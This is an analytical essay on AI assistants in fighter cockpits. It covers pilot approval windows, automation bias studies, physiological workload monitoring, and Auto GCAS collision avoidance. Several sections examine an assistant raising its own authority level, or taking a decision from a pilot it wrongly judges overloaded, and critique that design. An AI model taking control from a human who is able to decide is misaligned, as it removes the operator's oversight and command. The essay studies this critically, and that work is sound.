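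The situation can also shift after the pilot approves a change. If the threat turns away before the change takes effect, the reason for the approval no longer exists. Approvals for urgent changes should therefore expire.

The assistant should also check that the change worked. A radar that has accepted a command to transmit may not be transmitting properly, especially if its antenna is damaged. If the assistant confirms the change with the same self-test that reported the fault, one bad sensor can cause the assistant both to recommend the change and to report that it worked.

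### Changes that cannot be undone

A pilot cannot undo every change by switching back. Reversing a choice of display page or search pattern takes a second or two. But if an enemy has detected the fighter's radar, switching it off does not erase what the enemy learned about the fighter's position. Chaff, fuel tanks and missiles cannot be recovered once released. A pilot can reverse a route change, but only while there is enough fuel to return to the old route.

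The table above leaves out this difference because it treats the decision as final, but a pilot who stays silent can still transmit later. Suppose the fighter stays silent and transmits as soon as the other radar switches from searching to tracking. If that radar had already found the fighter, the penalty is higher than for transmitting at once, say 25 instead of 10. If it hadn't, the penalty is still 2. With a 40 per cent chance that the radar had already found the fighter, the average penalty is 11.2, compared with 16.0 for transmitting immediately.

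That plan is much better than either of the top two options in the table, and an assistant that generates only single actions would never offer it. But it depends on the warning receiver detecting the switch to tracking early enough to respond. An enemy who tracks the fighter with an infrared sensor gives no such signal, and the plan is then no better than staying silent.

When two options are almost equally good, an assistant should list the reversible one first and mark the other as irreversible. But doing nothing can also be irreversible. A pilot who delays releasing flares to be more certain about an incoming missile may lose the chance to use them.

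### Fitting approval into the time available

Approval is real only if the pilot can notice the recommendation, understand it, decide and act before the harm occurs. The software and the aircraft's systems use up some of the time as well:

*t*(advice) + *t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) + *t*(effect) ≤ *T*.

Here *T* is the time between the first detectable sign of danger and the harm, *t*(advice) is how long the assistant takes to make its recommendation, and *t*(effect) is how long the change takes to work after the pilot approves it.

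In another fictional case, the harm is eight seconds away. The assistant needs one second to produce advice and the change needs two to take effect, which leaves five for the pilot. If the pilot takes one second to notice the advice, two to understand it, one to decide and half a second to press the button, the approval arrives with half a second to spare. If the pilot spends one more second looking out of the window, the approval arrives half a second too late for the change to help.

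Pilots usually have around 3 to 5 seconds to make a decision, according to participants in the FCAS Forum, which discusses the responsible use of technology in the Future Combat Air System, a European programme for a new fighter and its drones. In April 2021, the group considered a demonstration in which AI would help find mobile air-defence vehicles that can fire four to six seconds after acquiring a target. The minutes, *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (FCAS Forum, 2021), also record the objection that 30 seconds for a decision in an aeroplane is "very unrealistic". Nobody at the meeting presented measurements, and the time available depends on the mission, but the estimate is a useful benchmark because it is much shorter than the times that many decision aids assume.

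*Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured how long aircrew take to make a very simple judgement. Forty military aircrew flew a low-level route in virtual reality for 15 minutes. Every 90 seconds, after a sound and a yellow flash, a target proposal appeared in the cockpit as if from an accompanying drone. It showed a target and a reference point, with a statement about where one lay relative to the other. Participants had up to ten seconds to mark the statement correct or incorrect.

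After the first flight, 18 of the participants spent about 45 minutes at an ordinary computer judging 160 such proposals, with feedback after each. The other 22 got no training. Everyone flew again 24 hours later.

| Measure | Trained, before | Trained, after | Untrained, before | Untrained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 48% | 25% | 51% | 43% |
| Response time | 7.5 s | 6.0 s | 7.9 s | 7.1 s |
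| Workload score | 14.0 | 12.5 | 14.4 | 13.2 |

Errors and response times fell significantly more in the trained group than in the group that only flew the simulator twice. Workload fell about equally in both groups, so the training improved performance but didn't make the task feel easier than practice alone did.

The first-flight error rates are the most worrying result. Half of the statements were false, so random guessing would have been wrong 50 per cent of the time. The aircrew did no better than that while flying low, even with 7.5 seconds or more to think. After training, they still got one proposal in four wrong, and their average response time was longer than the forum's window. If individual averages were normally distributed, only about three of the 18 trained participants would have averaged under five seconds.

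The aircrew were young, with an average age of about 24, and more experienced pilots might do better. The training used the same type of proposal as the test, so nobody knows whether the skill would carry over to a different judgement, such as whether to switch on a jammer. The participants also only had to check one spatial statement, which is easier than comparing three reconfigurations.

An assistant can save time by finding information faster. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Stanford group connected a language model to a flight simulator. The software combined live flight data and weather with passages retrieved from the aircraft's manuals, and recommended what to do. The same laboratory then worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School to test an iPad assistant in flight that searched checklists and manuals for relevant guidance.

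According to Stanford Report's *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (2026), 24 pilots from the school flew a Learjet 25 business jet through two custom scenarios, once without the assistant and once with it. The researchers wanted to measure workload, decision-making and how well pilots diagnosed system failures that are hard to interpret. They used a full-motion simulator for failures too dangerous to try in the air, as FlightGlobal also reported. In January 2026 the team was still analysing the results but had already built a new version that can speak and has vision.

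The trial shows that a language-model adviser can run in a real cockpit, but without the results we cannot tell whether pilots made better decisions. The assistant also covers only part of the recommendation cycle. When a warning light comes on, it returns guidance within seconds, so the pilot doesn't have to search a manual. That saves useful time if the pilot has minutes to deal with the fault, but if only five seconds are available, the guidance might arrive just as the time runs out.

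Better advice doesn't give the pilot more than five seconds to decide, so the assistant can add time only by starting earlier. The FCAS Forum participants also wanted the system to gather and process data early enough to give the operator both the information and the time to decide. In the radar example, the assistant could ask the pilot as soon as the antenna fails what to do if a new threat appears. The pilot could then consider whether to transmit without waiting until an enemy radar makes the decision urgent.

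### When the advice is wrong

Even with enough time, pilots often fail to catch bad advice. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automation over contrary evidence, can lead them to act on a wrong recommendation or miss a problem that the software did not flag.

Layton and colleagues provided some of the early evidence with the San Antonio flight. They divided 30 airline pilots into three groups of ten. The first group sketched its own routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and time. The second could also ask the computer for a route within chosen limits. The third had both tools and automatically received a suggestion at the start. One pilot in the first group chose the poor eastern route, as did three in the second and four in the third. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as four against one, in that direction, about 15 per cent of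 the time.

Nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion also worked out a different kind of route in detail, so they weren't simply accepting the suggestion. Several looked at a western route and rejected it only because moderate turbulence was forecast for part of it. They then fell back on the eastern route without considering what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west. Layton and colleagues concluded that "overreliance" is too shallow a label to guide design, because the software affected which questions the pilots asked.

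The computer's suggestions also helped when they were good, so removing them would have caused some poor choices as well as preventing others. In another case, four of the ten sketching pilots went south around a storm into headwinds, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Nineteen of the 20 pilots with access to computer-generated routes went north.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder compared two kinds of advice. Each of 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in which the aircraft met icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a display of the icing condition, and nine had a display that told them what to do. Both displays helped when their information was accurate, but when it was wrong, pilots using them performed worse than those with no aid. The drop in performance was especially large with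 the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

That result is directly relevant to the choice between "Antenna damaged, new radar to the north" and "Transmit". The command is quicker to read and act on, so it looks better when time is short. But when the command is wrong, the pilot has less information to check it against.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in more recent work with 32 airline pilots, who had to choose where to divert after their destination airport closed. The assistant's first choice was Hanover, which the airline also preferred, but Hanover was filling up with traffic and the assistant had no traffic data. The researchers had told the pilots that the assistant considered only the information in its table. Six of the eight who received recommendations still chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight who had no AI support.

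The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain. The confidence interval for the increase in risk runs from roughly no effect to a 39-fold rise. Only two pilots in the recommendation group thought of traffic, and both were among the three who had set the recommendations aside and reasoned for themselves.

Researchers still disagree about how far such results generalise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias with both newer AI tools and older automation, but its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks, such as guessing whether a criminal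 would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs.

That is some reason to expect fighter pilots to do better than online volunteers, but not a strong one, because Zhang and colleagues also tested professionals on a decision from their own job.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on time pressure in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI estimates. AI support improved their performance overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger because the experts relied more heavily on the AI. More experienced participants relied on it less.

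The 7 per cent is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' six pilots out of eight, because the studies tested different things. Zhang and colleagues tested whether pilots would notice a factor missing from the software's advice, whereas Rosbach and colleagues used a range of images, and the AI was right about some of them. A pilot with a generally reliable assistant will also meet wrong advice only occasionally. If the bias works the same way in the air, wrong advice will do the most harm when the pilot is in a hurry, because the pilot will then follow it further.

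### What the remedies cost in time

Designers have proposed several ways to keep people from simply accepting recommendations, the most obvious of which is to show more than one option. Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer display the best route of each type, such as the best one north of a storm and the best one south of it, so that the pilot has to look at the data to choose. They also warned that pilots might fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one that the computer had not found.

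Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the warning was justified. Their software recommended up to three airports, and most pilots still overlooked the traffic at Hanover. The recommendations all came from the same table, so pilots could not discover what the table left out by comparing them. Several options help the pilot most when they differ in kind, as staying silent, transmitting and turning away do. Even then, they cannot replace an option removed by a limit the pilot can't see. A short line such as "wingman option removed, position 12 seconds old" would address that problem more directly.

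Reading several options takes time. Trained aircrew in Hurault and colleagues' study spent six seconds on one statement, so a fighter pilot is unlikely to compare three reconfigurations properly in five seconds. A list of options suits a diversion to another airfield, but a single proposal is more practical for jamming a missile site that is already tracking the fighter. The quality of that proposal depends on work the designers and the pilot did beforehand.

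Another remedy is to have the pilot decide before seeing the advice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that users record their own view first, to stop the AI's answer from anchoring their judgement. The pilots who thought of the traffic at Hanover had done something like this unprompted. But the whole decision takes longer, because the pilot makes the first judgement without help and then has to compare it with the recommendation. If the first judgement alone uses the available five seconds, the pilot has no time to use the advice.

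Asking for that judgement earlier avoids much of the drawback. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of their assistant that ran throughout the flight and marked possible problems at nearby airports before anything went wrong. When a passenger had a medical emergency, pilots could use a plan they had already made. In the Hanover scenario, three of the eight pilots who had this continuous support and recommendations overlooked the traffic, half as many as with recommendations alone. The groups were too small to show that the extra support caused the improvement.

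Early planning also went wrong. After an engine failure, pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine. By the time they chose an airport, the aircraft had moved and they had to get their bearings again. Many had prepared for an urgent landing, but when their destination closed, they needed a different kind of plan. In combat, a pilot's early plan could become outdated within seconds.

Making a judgement well in advance doesn't remove the influence of advice either. The pathologists had all made their own estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's, yet the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as their own in the final answer. They may have forgotten their first estimates by then, so this was not a fair test of making a judgement immediately before seeing the advice. It does suggest that pilots need to refresh in flight the judgements they made at the briefing.

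The interface can deliberately slow the pilot down at the moment of approval. Mitchell and colleagues recommend explicit verification before an AI agent takes a consequential step, possibly with alternatives shown. In a cockpit, this might mean a second press, or a separate switch for transmitting that the pilot cannot confuse with the ordinary "accept" button. The switch is probably faster than a second prompt because the pilot has nothing new to read. It also guards against an accidental transmission if the list changes order just as the pilot presses "accept".

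In the eight-second case above, the pilot had half a second to spare, so if a second press took one second, the approval would come too late. A designer has to know the time budget before adding friction, and should add it only where the spare time is longer than the delay. Where there isn't enough time, the pilot can make the decision on the ground, in the task-by-task agreement that gives the assistant its authority.

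Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them rely on AI less. They also describe approval fatigue, in which users who face repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. A pilot who had to give extra confirmation for every display page and search pattern would soon press twice without reading. It makes more sense to reserve extra confirmation for changes such as transmitting, dropping tanks or firing, and only when the pilot has time to use the pause.

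## Monitoring the pilot and shifting authority under overload

Approval fatigue would be less of a problem if the assistant asked fewer questions when the pilot was busy. Pilot-state monitoring provides the estimate of workload that this requires. The assistant can then hold back a minor message, or speak instead of adding text to a crowded display. It can also raise its authority level and do more without waiting for approval. A wrong estimate usually does little harm if it only delays a message, but it is more serious if it leads the assistant to take a decision away from a pilot who was able to make it.

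### What the monitor measures

The Cognitive Cockpit's monitor, as Taylor and colleagues describe it, uses body sensors to record the pilot's brain activity, heartbeat, eye movements, breathing, skin temperature and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. It also tracks where the pilot is looking, how much they are talking and which controls they are using. It interprets these data using the pilot's own workload ratings and the flight context, such as altitude, G-force and current threats.

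The monitor uses these inputs to estimate the pilot's stress, alertness and intentions, along with separate loads on the eyes, ears and hands. In the 2001 demonstration, a control station showed nine such estimates in green, yellow or red. Separate load estimates are more useful than one workload score because a pilot whose eyes are fully occupied may still be able to take in a spoken message.

Most of the signals mean little alone. For example, a pilot whose aircraft is nose-down and accelerating can feel level, because the otoliths, the parts of the inner ear that sense gravity and acceleration, respond to both at once. Looking outside would correct the illusion, but suppose the pilot is comparing routes on a map. The aircraft's instruments register the dive, the eye tracker shows the pilot looking at the map, and brain activity at the back of the head suggests heavy visual and spatial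 work. Each of these signals is ordinary in a fighter, but together they suggest that the pilot is unaware of the dive and would probably miss another symbol on the display.

### Three types of disorientation, three sets of authority levels

That pilot has Type I spatial disorientation, which means being disoriented without knowing it. In Type II, the pilot knows that something is wrong and tries to cope, for example by flying on instruments despite a strong feeling that the aircraft is banking. In Type III, the pilot knows that something is wrong but can't overcome the disorientation. Taylor and colleagues group loss of consciousness from high G with Type III, since that pilot can't recover the aircraft either.

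They set out what the software could detect in each type and how far it should then raise its authority. The numbers in the table are PACT levels, from 1 (advice on request) to 4 (action unless the pilot stops it).

| | Type I: unaware | Type II: trying to cope | Type III: unable to cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs from the pilot | Weak. Relaxed, head down, no corrective inputs | Strong. Eyes on instruments, corrective inputs, less speech, faster heartbeat | Clear. High stress and muddled actions, or no action at all if unconscious |
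| Signs from the aircraft | Strong. Attitude, altitude or speed drifting | Usually clear, but the flight path can be normal | Clear. Extreme attitude, ground or obstacles close |
| Flight control and recovery | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
| Ground collision avoidance | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 |
| Mission replanning | No change | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Jamming, decoys and other defences | 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 |

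Taylor and colleagues consider Type I the most dangerous, and the pilot's body shows the least sign of it. The software has to detect it from the aircraft drifting off plan while the pilot does nothing to correct it. Body sensors add the most information in Types II and III, when the aircraft's behaviour has usually already made the problem obvious.

The levels never reach 5, full automation, so the pilot always keeps a veto in theory. If the pilot is unconscious, the recovery goes ahead because the pilot cannot veto it. The list does not include weapons, so the monitor's estimate never reduces the pilot's control over firing.

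In the script's last episode, a Type I case, the pilot keeps looking down at the route information after the fuel leak. The pilot doesn't respond to advice to drop the external tanks and climb, and the aircraft loses height. The assistant raises flight control to level 2 and says "Check altitude", then raises collision avoidance to level 3 and says "Check flight plan". The pilot acknowledges both and starts the climb.

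The script makes Type I disorientation easier to detect than it should be, because the monitor also detects stress in the pilot. By Taylor and colleagues' own account, a pilot with this type of disorientation should look relaxed, so the monitor would have less evidence in a real case.

### What current sensors can tell apart

In one of the broadest recent tests of the sensors, German researchers put 14 airline pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator for an hour and monitored them with eight measurement methods simultaneously (Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues, 2026, *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit*). The pilots held their altitude while setting headings they heard over the audio. In the easiest blocks they set each heading as soon as they heard it, and in the hardest they set the heading from three commands earlier, so they had to keep several in memory.

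Brain activity, blood oxygen in the brain and heart rate distinguished the levels of difficulty. *Psychophysiological measurements of mental workload for military pilots* (Sammito, Hamann and colleagues, 2025), which appears to cover the same experiment, reports no significant differences in eye tracking, breathing, skin conductance, temperature or blood pressure. The team used eye tracking to measure only where pilots looked and how often they shifted their gaze, and pupil size might have distinguished the levels better.

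Measuring workload would be harder in a fighter cockpit than in Hamann and colleagues' experiment. They averaged brain signals over blocks of about five minutes, but a fighter pilot's overload may last only ten seconds. They also excluded two pilots who arrived sleepy, which made the experiment cleaner but left open whether the same signals can distinguish a hard task from a tired pilot. They write that measures have to be "specific" to workload as well as sensitive to it. A heart rate that rises with workload is sensitive, but if it also rises with fear, heat and physical effort, it isn't specific, because the cause of a rise is unclear. They conclude that no combination of sensors yet gives a precise measure of workload.

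EPIIC (Enhanced Pilot Interfaces and Interactions for Fighter Cockpit), a European project on future fighter cockpits, faces the same difficulty. Thales, which coordinates it, says the project involves 27 companies and research organisations and has 75 million euros from the European Defence Fund. The European Commission's *Enhanced Pilot Interfaces & Interactions for fighter Cockpit* (2022) puts the total cost at 77.8 million, so public money covers nearly all of it. Thales plans a helmet that can hold sensors for blood oxygen, heart rate and brain activity, and the consortium is evaluating a virtual assistant that takes the pilot's physiological state into account.

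Indra, the Spanish member of the consortium working on crew monitoring, has published a framework for estimating the pilot's state. *Comprehensive Study on Fighter Pilot Attention and Vigilance Monitoring*, by Calvo Córdoba, Rivas Vidal and colleagues, proposes three outputs: alertness, performance and incapacitation. It matches nine kinds of sensor against ten conditions, from drowsiness to attentional tunnelling, in which a pilot fixes on one thing and neglects the rest. Eye trackers respond to all ten conditions, and heart and brain sensors to eight each. These sensors are useful for detecting a change in the pilot, but because each responds to so many conditions, the cause is harder to identify. The researchers hope to separate the conditions by combining sensors, but had not yet tested the framework in experiments.

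HAT.tec (2023), a German company in the consortium, describes how an assistant could use such an estimate. The software contains a model of crew behavior and a set of dos and don'ts for dealing with people. It combines the crew's state with sensor data and the mission plan, then determines whether, how and when to interact. It can send the result to other automation or change the cockpit displays.

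Published trials of the whole chain, from sensor to changed behaviour, are hard to find. EPIIC held demonstrations with active Spanish fighter pilots, but Laudien, Huttner and colleagues report in *My aircraft talks to me* that the pilots assessed each way of interacting, such as synthetic speech or gestures, separately. By mid-2026 the first phase was nearly over and the consortium had announced a 36-month successor that will include prototypes, according to the EASN newsletter's *EPIIC Accelerates the Future of Human-Centric Cockpit Innovation* (2026).

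*Prediction of Pilot Performance During Startle Events* (Gambiraza, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) reports an EPIIC experiment in which 17 military cadets took physiological and mental tests and were then startled in a flight simulator. Predictions based on the tests had a correlation of 0.70 with how well the cadets flew. They were off by 2.5 degrees on average, compared with 3.5 for guessing the typical score. Useful predictors included how quickly a cadet's startle reflex faded and how fast the heart slowed after a threat. Because these traits were measured on the ground beforehand, the result could help set a pilot's personal thresholds but doesn't show that an assistant can detect startle as it happens.

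### AdaptiveCoPilot and VIPR

*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that adjusts its help to the pilot's measured mental load. In a ground-based virtual reality simulation of a Black Hawk helicopter, eight licensed pilots worked through nine preflight procedures. A headband of light sensors measured blood oxygen at the front of the brain, and three classifiers used the readings to label working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, optimal or overloaded. A language model then chose what help to give. An overloaded pilot might see only a ghostly hand pointing at the next switch, while an underloaded one would also get text and speech.

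Each pilot did the procedures with a paper checklist, with adaptive help, and with help in a randomly chosen form. The odds of an optimal working-memory reading were about twice as high with adaptive help as with the checklist. Attention readings showed no difference. Perception readings were better with adaptive help than with the checklist, but better still with random help. The pilots made about a third fewer errors with the checklist than with adaptive help. The paper's abstract reports shorter completion times with adaptive help, but the difference in times was not statistically significant.

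The pilots spent more time in what the classifier labelled the optimal memory state but made more mistakes. Wen and colleagues suspect complacency, meaning that pilots relaxed because the system was guiding them. The label may also be a poor measure of performance. They also found that the language model confused attention problems with perception problems, so some of its help was probably wrong for the pilot's state. The study had eight participants, too few to settle which explanation is right. Even so, a system that improves its own readings of the pilot while errors rise is a bad candidate for deciding when to take on more authority.

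The classifier also works on ten-second stretches of data. If pilots have three to five seconds for a decision, as participants in the FCAS Forum estimated, much of the data used to detect overload will have been recorded before the event that caused it.

A pilot can also be calm and alert but unaware of a missile, which a heart sensor cannot detect. VIPR (Virtual Intelligent Peer-Reasoning agent) is designed to estimate what the pilot knows. Johns Hopkins APL's *AI Copilots Set to Engage the Future of Air Combat* (2024) describes one neural network that infers the pilot's observations, beliefs and intentions, and another that predicts what enemy aircraft will do. When the software calculates that the pilot has missed something critical, it alerts the pilot. It can also switch from acting as copilot to flying the aircraft.

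VIPR can misjudge the pilot's awareness of a threat in two ways, one much more dangerous than the other. If it wrongly infers that the pilot has missed a threat, it repeats something the pilot already knows. But it may also infer that the pilot has seen a threat when they haven't, and stay silent when a warning would have saved the aircraft. A cautious designer would therefore have VIPR suppress a missile warning only on strong evidence that the pilot is aware of the missile, and would accept some redundant warnings.

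When the laboratory described VIPR in June 2024, the evidence that it works was anecdotal, and formal tests with pilots were still to come. Former pilots on the team were smiling after they tried it. John Winder, a computer scientist who co-leads the project and is not a pilot, survived about eight seconds in the simulation on his own but won with VIPR's help. VIPR can also fly the aircraft, so his win is weak evidence of how well it tracks a trained pilot's blind spots.

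### Six hundred false alarms

Incapacitation is the most serious condition a monitor can report, but it is also the rarest, which makes alarms hard to trust. If a pilot becomes incapacitated once in every 10,000 flight hours and the monitor checks once a minute, it makes 600,000 checks for each real event. A false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would then produce about 600 false alarms for each real one. These figures are illustrative, but for any event this rare, false alarms will far outnumber real ones unless the false alarm rate is extremely low.

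A pilot flying 200 hours a year would get about 12 false alarms a year and have one real incapacitation every 50 years. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the alarm does. An unnecessary "Check altitude" once a month would be a minor nuisance, but most pilots would want the software switched off if it took the controls unnecessarily that often.

Cross-checking against the flight path helps. Suppose the assistant acts only if the aircraft is also on a dangerous path, and that the aircraft is on such a path in 1 per cent of minutes when the pilot is well and 90 per cent when the pilot is incapacitated.

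| Rule | False alarms per 10,000 hours | Real events caught | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body monitor alone, missing nothing | 600 | 1 | 0.2% |
| With flight path, errors unrelated | 6 | 0.9 | 13% |
| With flight path, errors related | 120 | 0.9 | 0.7% |

The second row optimistically assumes that false alarms from the body sensors are no more likely in a dive than in level flight. A hard turn close to the ground makes the flight path look dangerous, and straining against the high G also raises the pilot's heart rate and disturbs the brain signal. In the last row, the path looks dangerous during 20 per cent of the false alarms, and most of the benefit disappears.

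Measuring the causes of incapacitation may help more. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Integrated Cockpit Sensing System (ICS)* records breathing-air pressure, oxygen, cabin pressure and G-force alongside the pilot's physiological responses, and the laboratory was preparing it for flight tests in January 2024. An unusual heartbeat while the oxygen supply is failing deserves far more attention than the same heartbeat with normal oxygen.

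The flight-path check also misses real cases. If a pilot passes out from lack of oxygen while the autopilot holds the aircraft level, the path will look normal until the fuel runs out. Taylor and colleagues note that some Type II disorientation occurs in normal flight. An overloaded pilot may also fail to notice a threat while the aircraft stays on a safe path.

Low flying leaves very little time for either check. At 450 knots, a fighter in a five-degree dive loses about 66 feet a second and hits the ground from 200 feet in three seconds, so one check a minute is useless. Checking every second would mean 60 times as many chances for a false alarm, though the number of separate alarms would grow by less because consecutive readings are so similar. This is a good reason to trigger automatic recovery based on the flight path, without waiting to determine whether the pilot is unconscious.

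### Taking authority from a pilot who cannot object

Overload is much more common than incapacitation, so rarity is less of a problem. The bigger difficulty is that the monitor can mistake stress for overload. Suppose a pilot is overloaded for 50 of 100 minutes of combat, and the monitor detects 40 of those 50. If it also gives false alarms in five of the other 50 minutes, 89 per cent of its alarms are right. If the stress of being shot at triggers it in 25 of those other minutes, the figure falls to 62 per cent. During these false alarms the pilot is frightened but coping, and a system that responded by raising its own authority would take decisions away from the pilot for no good reason.

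Raising a task from level 3 to level 4 also stops the assistant from waiting for an answer, which an overloaded pilot is especially likely not to give. At the end of the Cognitive Cockpit script, the assistant raises electronic countermeasures from level 3 to level 4 because it estimates that the pilot's capacity is reduced.

The pilot can still object, but only after hearing the announcement. Under heavy workload people can fail to notice even alarms, an effect called inattentional deafness. *How Does Cognitive Fatigue and Mental Workload Influence Alarm Detection*, by Massé, Bartheye and Fabre, studies this effect in a flight simulator. The overload that triggers the veto arrangement can therefore prevent the pilot from using the veto. The assistant must also announce the change of level, and an overloaded pilot may miss that message too.

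A pilot with Type I disorientation would object and say "I'm fine", just as a pilot who is coping would. Taylor and colleagues let the pilot question or override any of the changes, which is hard to avoid if the pilot is to stay in command. The assistant may therefore have to obey a pilot with Type I disorientation, the case Taylor and colleagues consider most dangerous.

The main defence of these shifts in authority is that the pilot agreed to them during mission planning, so the assistant is carrying out the pilot's own decision. This argument is strong when the pilot is unconscious. Few pilots would want the software to wait for an approval they could not give, and an automatic recovery does little harm compared with a crash.

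It is weaker for overload because the pilot cannot predict or check the trigger. When a contract lowers the level for chaff at 30 per cent remaining, the pilot understands the figure and can read it on the gauge. "Reduced pilot capacity" is the output of a model, and the pilot cannot know at the briefing which mixture of heartbeat, gaze and brain activity will produce it, or check it in the air. In the script, the assistant raises the countermeasures to level 4 after the pilot has answered both warnings correctly and begun the climb. Many pilots who agreed to the rule would be surprised if it were applied then.

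Designers could tie more of the changes in authority to events the pilot can see, such as two missiles in the air at once, and use the monitor mainly to choose how to present information. If the monitor's estimate is wrong, the pilot then gets a badly timed message but still makes the decision. Where the estimate does raise an authority level, it makes sense to limit the change to actions that do little harm if they prove unnecessary, which is truer of releasing flares than of jamming.

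### The data after the flight

A monitor that detects overload also collects medical information. Calvo Córdoba and colleagues link excessive vigilance to depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. EPIIC's open call for new technology asked for ways to monitor the crew's emotional state in real time, according to FLYING Magazine's *EU-Funded EPIIC Makes Call for Fighter Pilot, Cockpit Innovations*. Some monitors also need to be calibrated with a stored profile of each pilot. *A passive brain computer interface for predicting pilot workload* (2024) found that it is feasible to classify workload without calibration, so designers may be able to avoid storing some of these profiles.

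Gambiraza and colleagues mention pilot selection as a use for their results. Pilots who expect a stressful flight to count against them in a promotion or medical review have a reason to wear the sensors loosely or leave them off, which makes the monitor work worse in flight. An air force could reduce that risk by deleting the raw signals after landing unless the pilot agrees to keep them or an accident investigator needs them.

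## Acting without asking in collision avoidance and missile evasion

When a fighter is about to hit the ground, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control without asking the pilot or estimating whether the pilot is awake. It rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. It entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014 and began to reach F-35s in 2019. Auto GCAS follows fixed rules and does not learn, so it is far simpler than a tactical AI, but it has been in operational use for years.

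Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes the rescue of a student pilot who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 G. The F-16 fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds, while the instructor, in another jet, kept calling "Two recover" over the radio. Less than four seconds before impact, the student's aircraft automatically rolled upright and climbed. The instructor learned why only when the two watched the recording afterwards.

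Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Earlier systems only warned the pilot, which Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, say wasn't enough because warnings were prone to false alarms and an unconscious or disoriented pilot could not respond to them properly.

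### The last moment to pull up

*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a NASA flight-test briefing by Skoog, describes the collision avoidance software's cycle. The software gets the aircraft's position and motion from the existing navigation system and scans a stored terrain map along the path ahead. It then groups the terrain points into distance bands and keeps the highest point in each to produce a simple profile of the ground.

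The software then simulates an escape starting at that moment: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5-g pull and a climb. The simulation accounts for the aircraft's weight, configuration and available thrust. The pilot keeps control until the simulated escape would only just clear the terrain, at which point the flight controls carry it out.

A simplified calculation shows when that happens. If an aircraft flies at speed *V* in a dive at angle *γ*, and takes time *t* to roll upright before pulling *n* times the force of gravity, it loses roughly this much height before it levels out:

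*H* = *Vt* sin *γ* + *V*²(1 − cos *γ*) / [(*n* − 1)*g*].

The first term is the height lost during the roll, and the second is the height lost in the pull-up. The formula assumes constant speed over flat ground, and slightly overstates the loss in a 5-g pull. For a fighter at 450 knots that needs one second to roll, it gives these heights:

| Dive angle | Lost in the roll | Lost in the pull | Latest height to start | Height 1.5 seconds earlier |
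|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 130 ft | 70 ft | 200 ft | 400 ft |
| 45° | 540 ft | 1,310 ft | 1,850 ft | 2,650 ft |
| 60° | 660 ft | 2,240 ft | 2,900 ft | 3,880 ft |

A fixed trigger height would therefore fail, because a trigger at 2,900 feet would interrupt every low-level flight and one at 400 feet would act far too late in a steep dive. Skoog's team instead measured the margin in seconds, which accounts for speed, dive angle and the aircraft's performance.

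How hard the aircraft pulls up also matters. At 2 g instead of 5 g, the fighter in the 45-degree dive would have to start its recovery about three times as high. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, write that a hard pull in military aircraft lets the system wait longer, so it interferes less.

### Why preventing the crash comes third

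Auto GCAS has three design priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the mission, and avoid the collision. According to Airman Magazine, the first means that the system must not make the aircraft depart from controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or endanger either. The second means that pilots must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and hold close formation.

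Ranking collision avoidance last among the system's priorities determines when the automatic recovery starts. A designer who cared only about avoiding collisions would start it early to leave room for errors. The system would then take control from pilots in dives they were handling safely, and many would switch it off.

To find out how early was too early, test pilots flew toward terrain and pulled up when they reached their comfort threshold. Their anxiety ratings afterward showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Lyons and colleagues call the time between that threshold and the last possible recovery the "nuisance budget". In Aviation Today (2018), the test pilot Billie Flynn put the threshold at 1.5 seconds.

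In the 45-degree dive, a budget of 1.5 seconds means the software has to start the recovery between 2,650 and 1,850 feet. Errors in the map, the navigation and the autopilot have to fit into those 800 feet. If they add up to 300 feet, the software can start the recovery at 2,150 feet and avoid the ground without interfering with the pilot. If they add up to 1,000 feet, no starting height meets both requirements, and under the order of priorities the designer has to accept that some recoveries will start too late.

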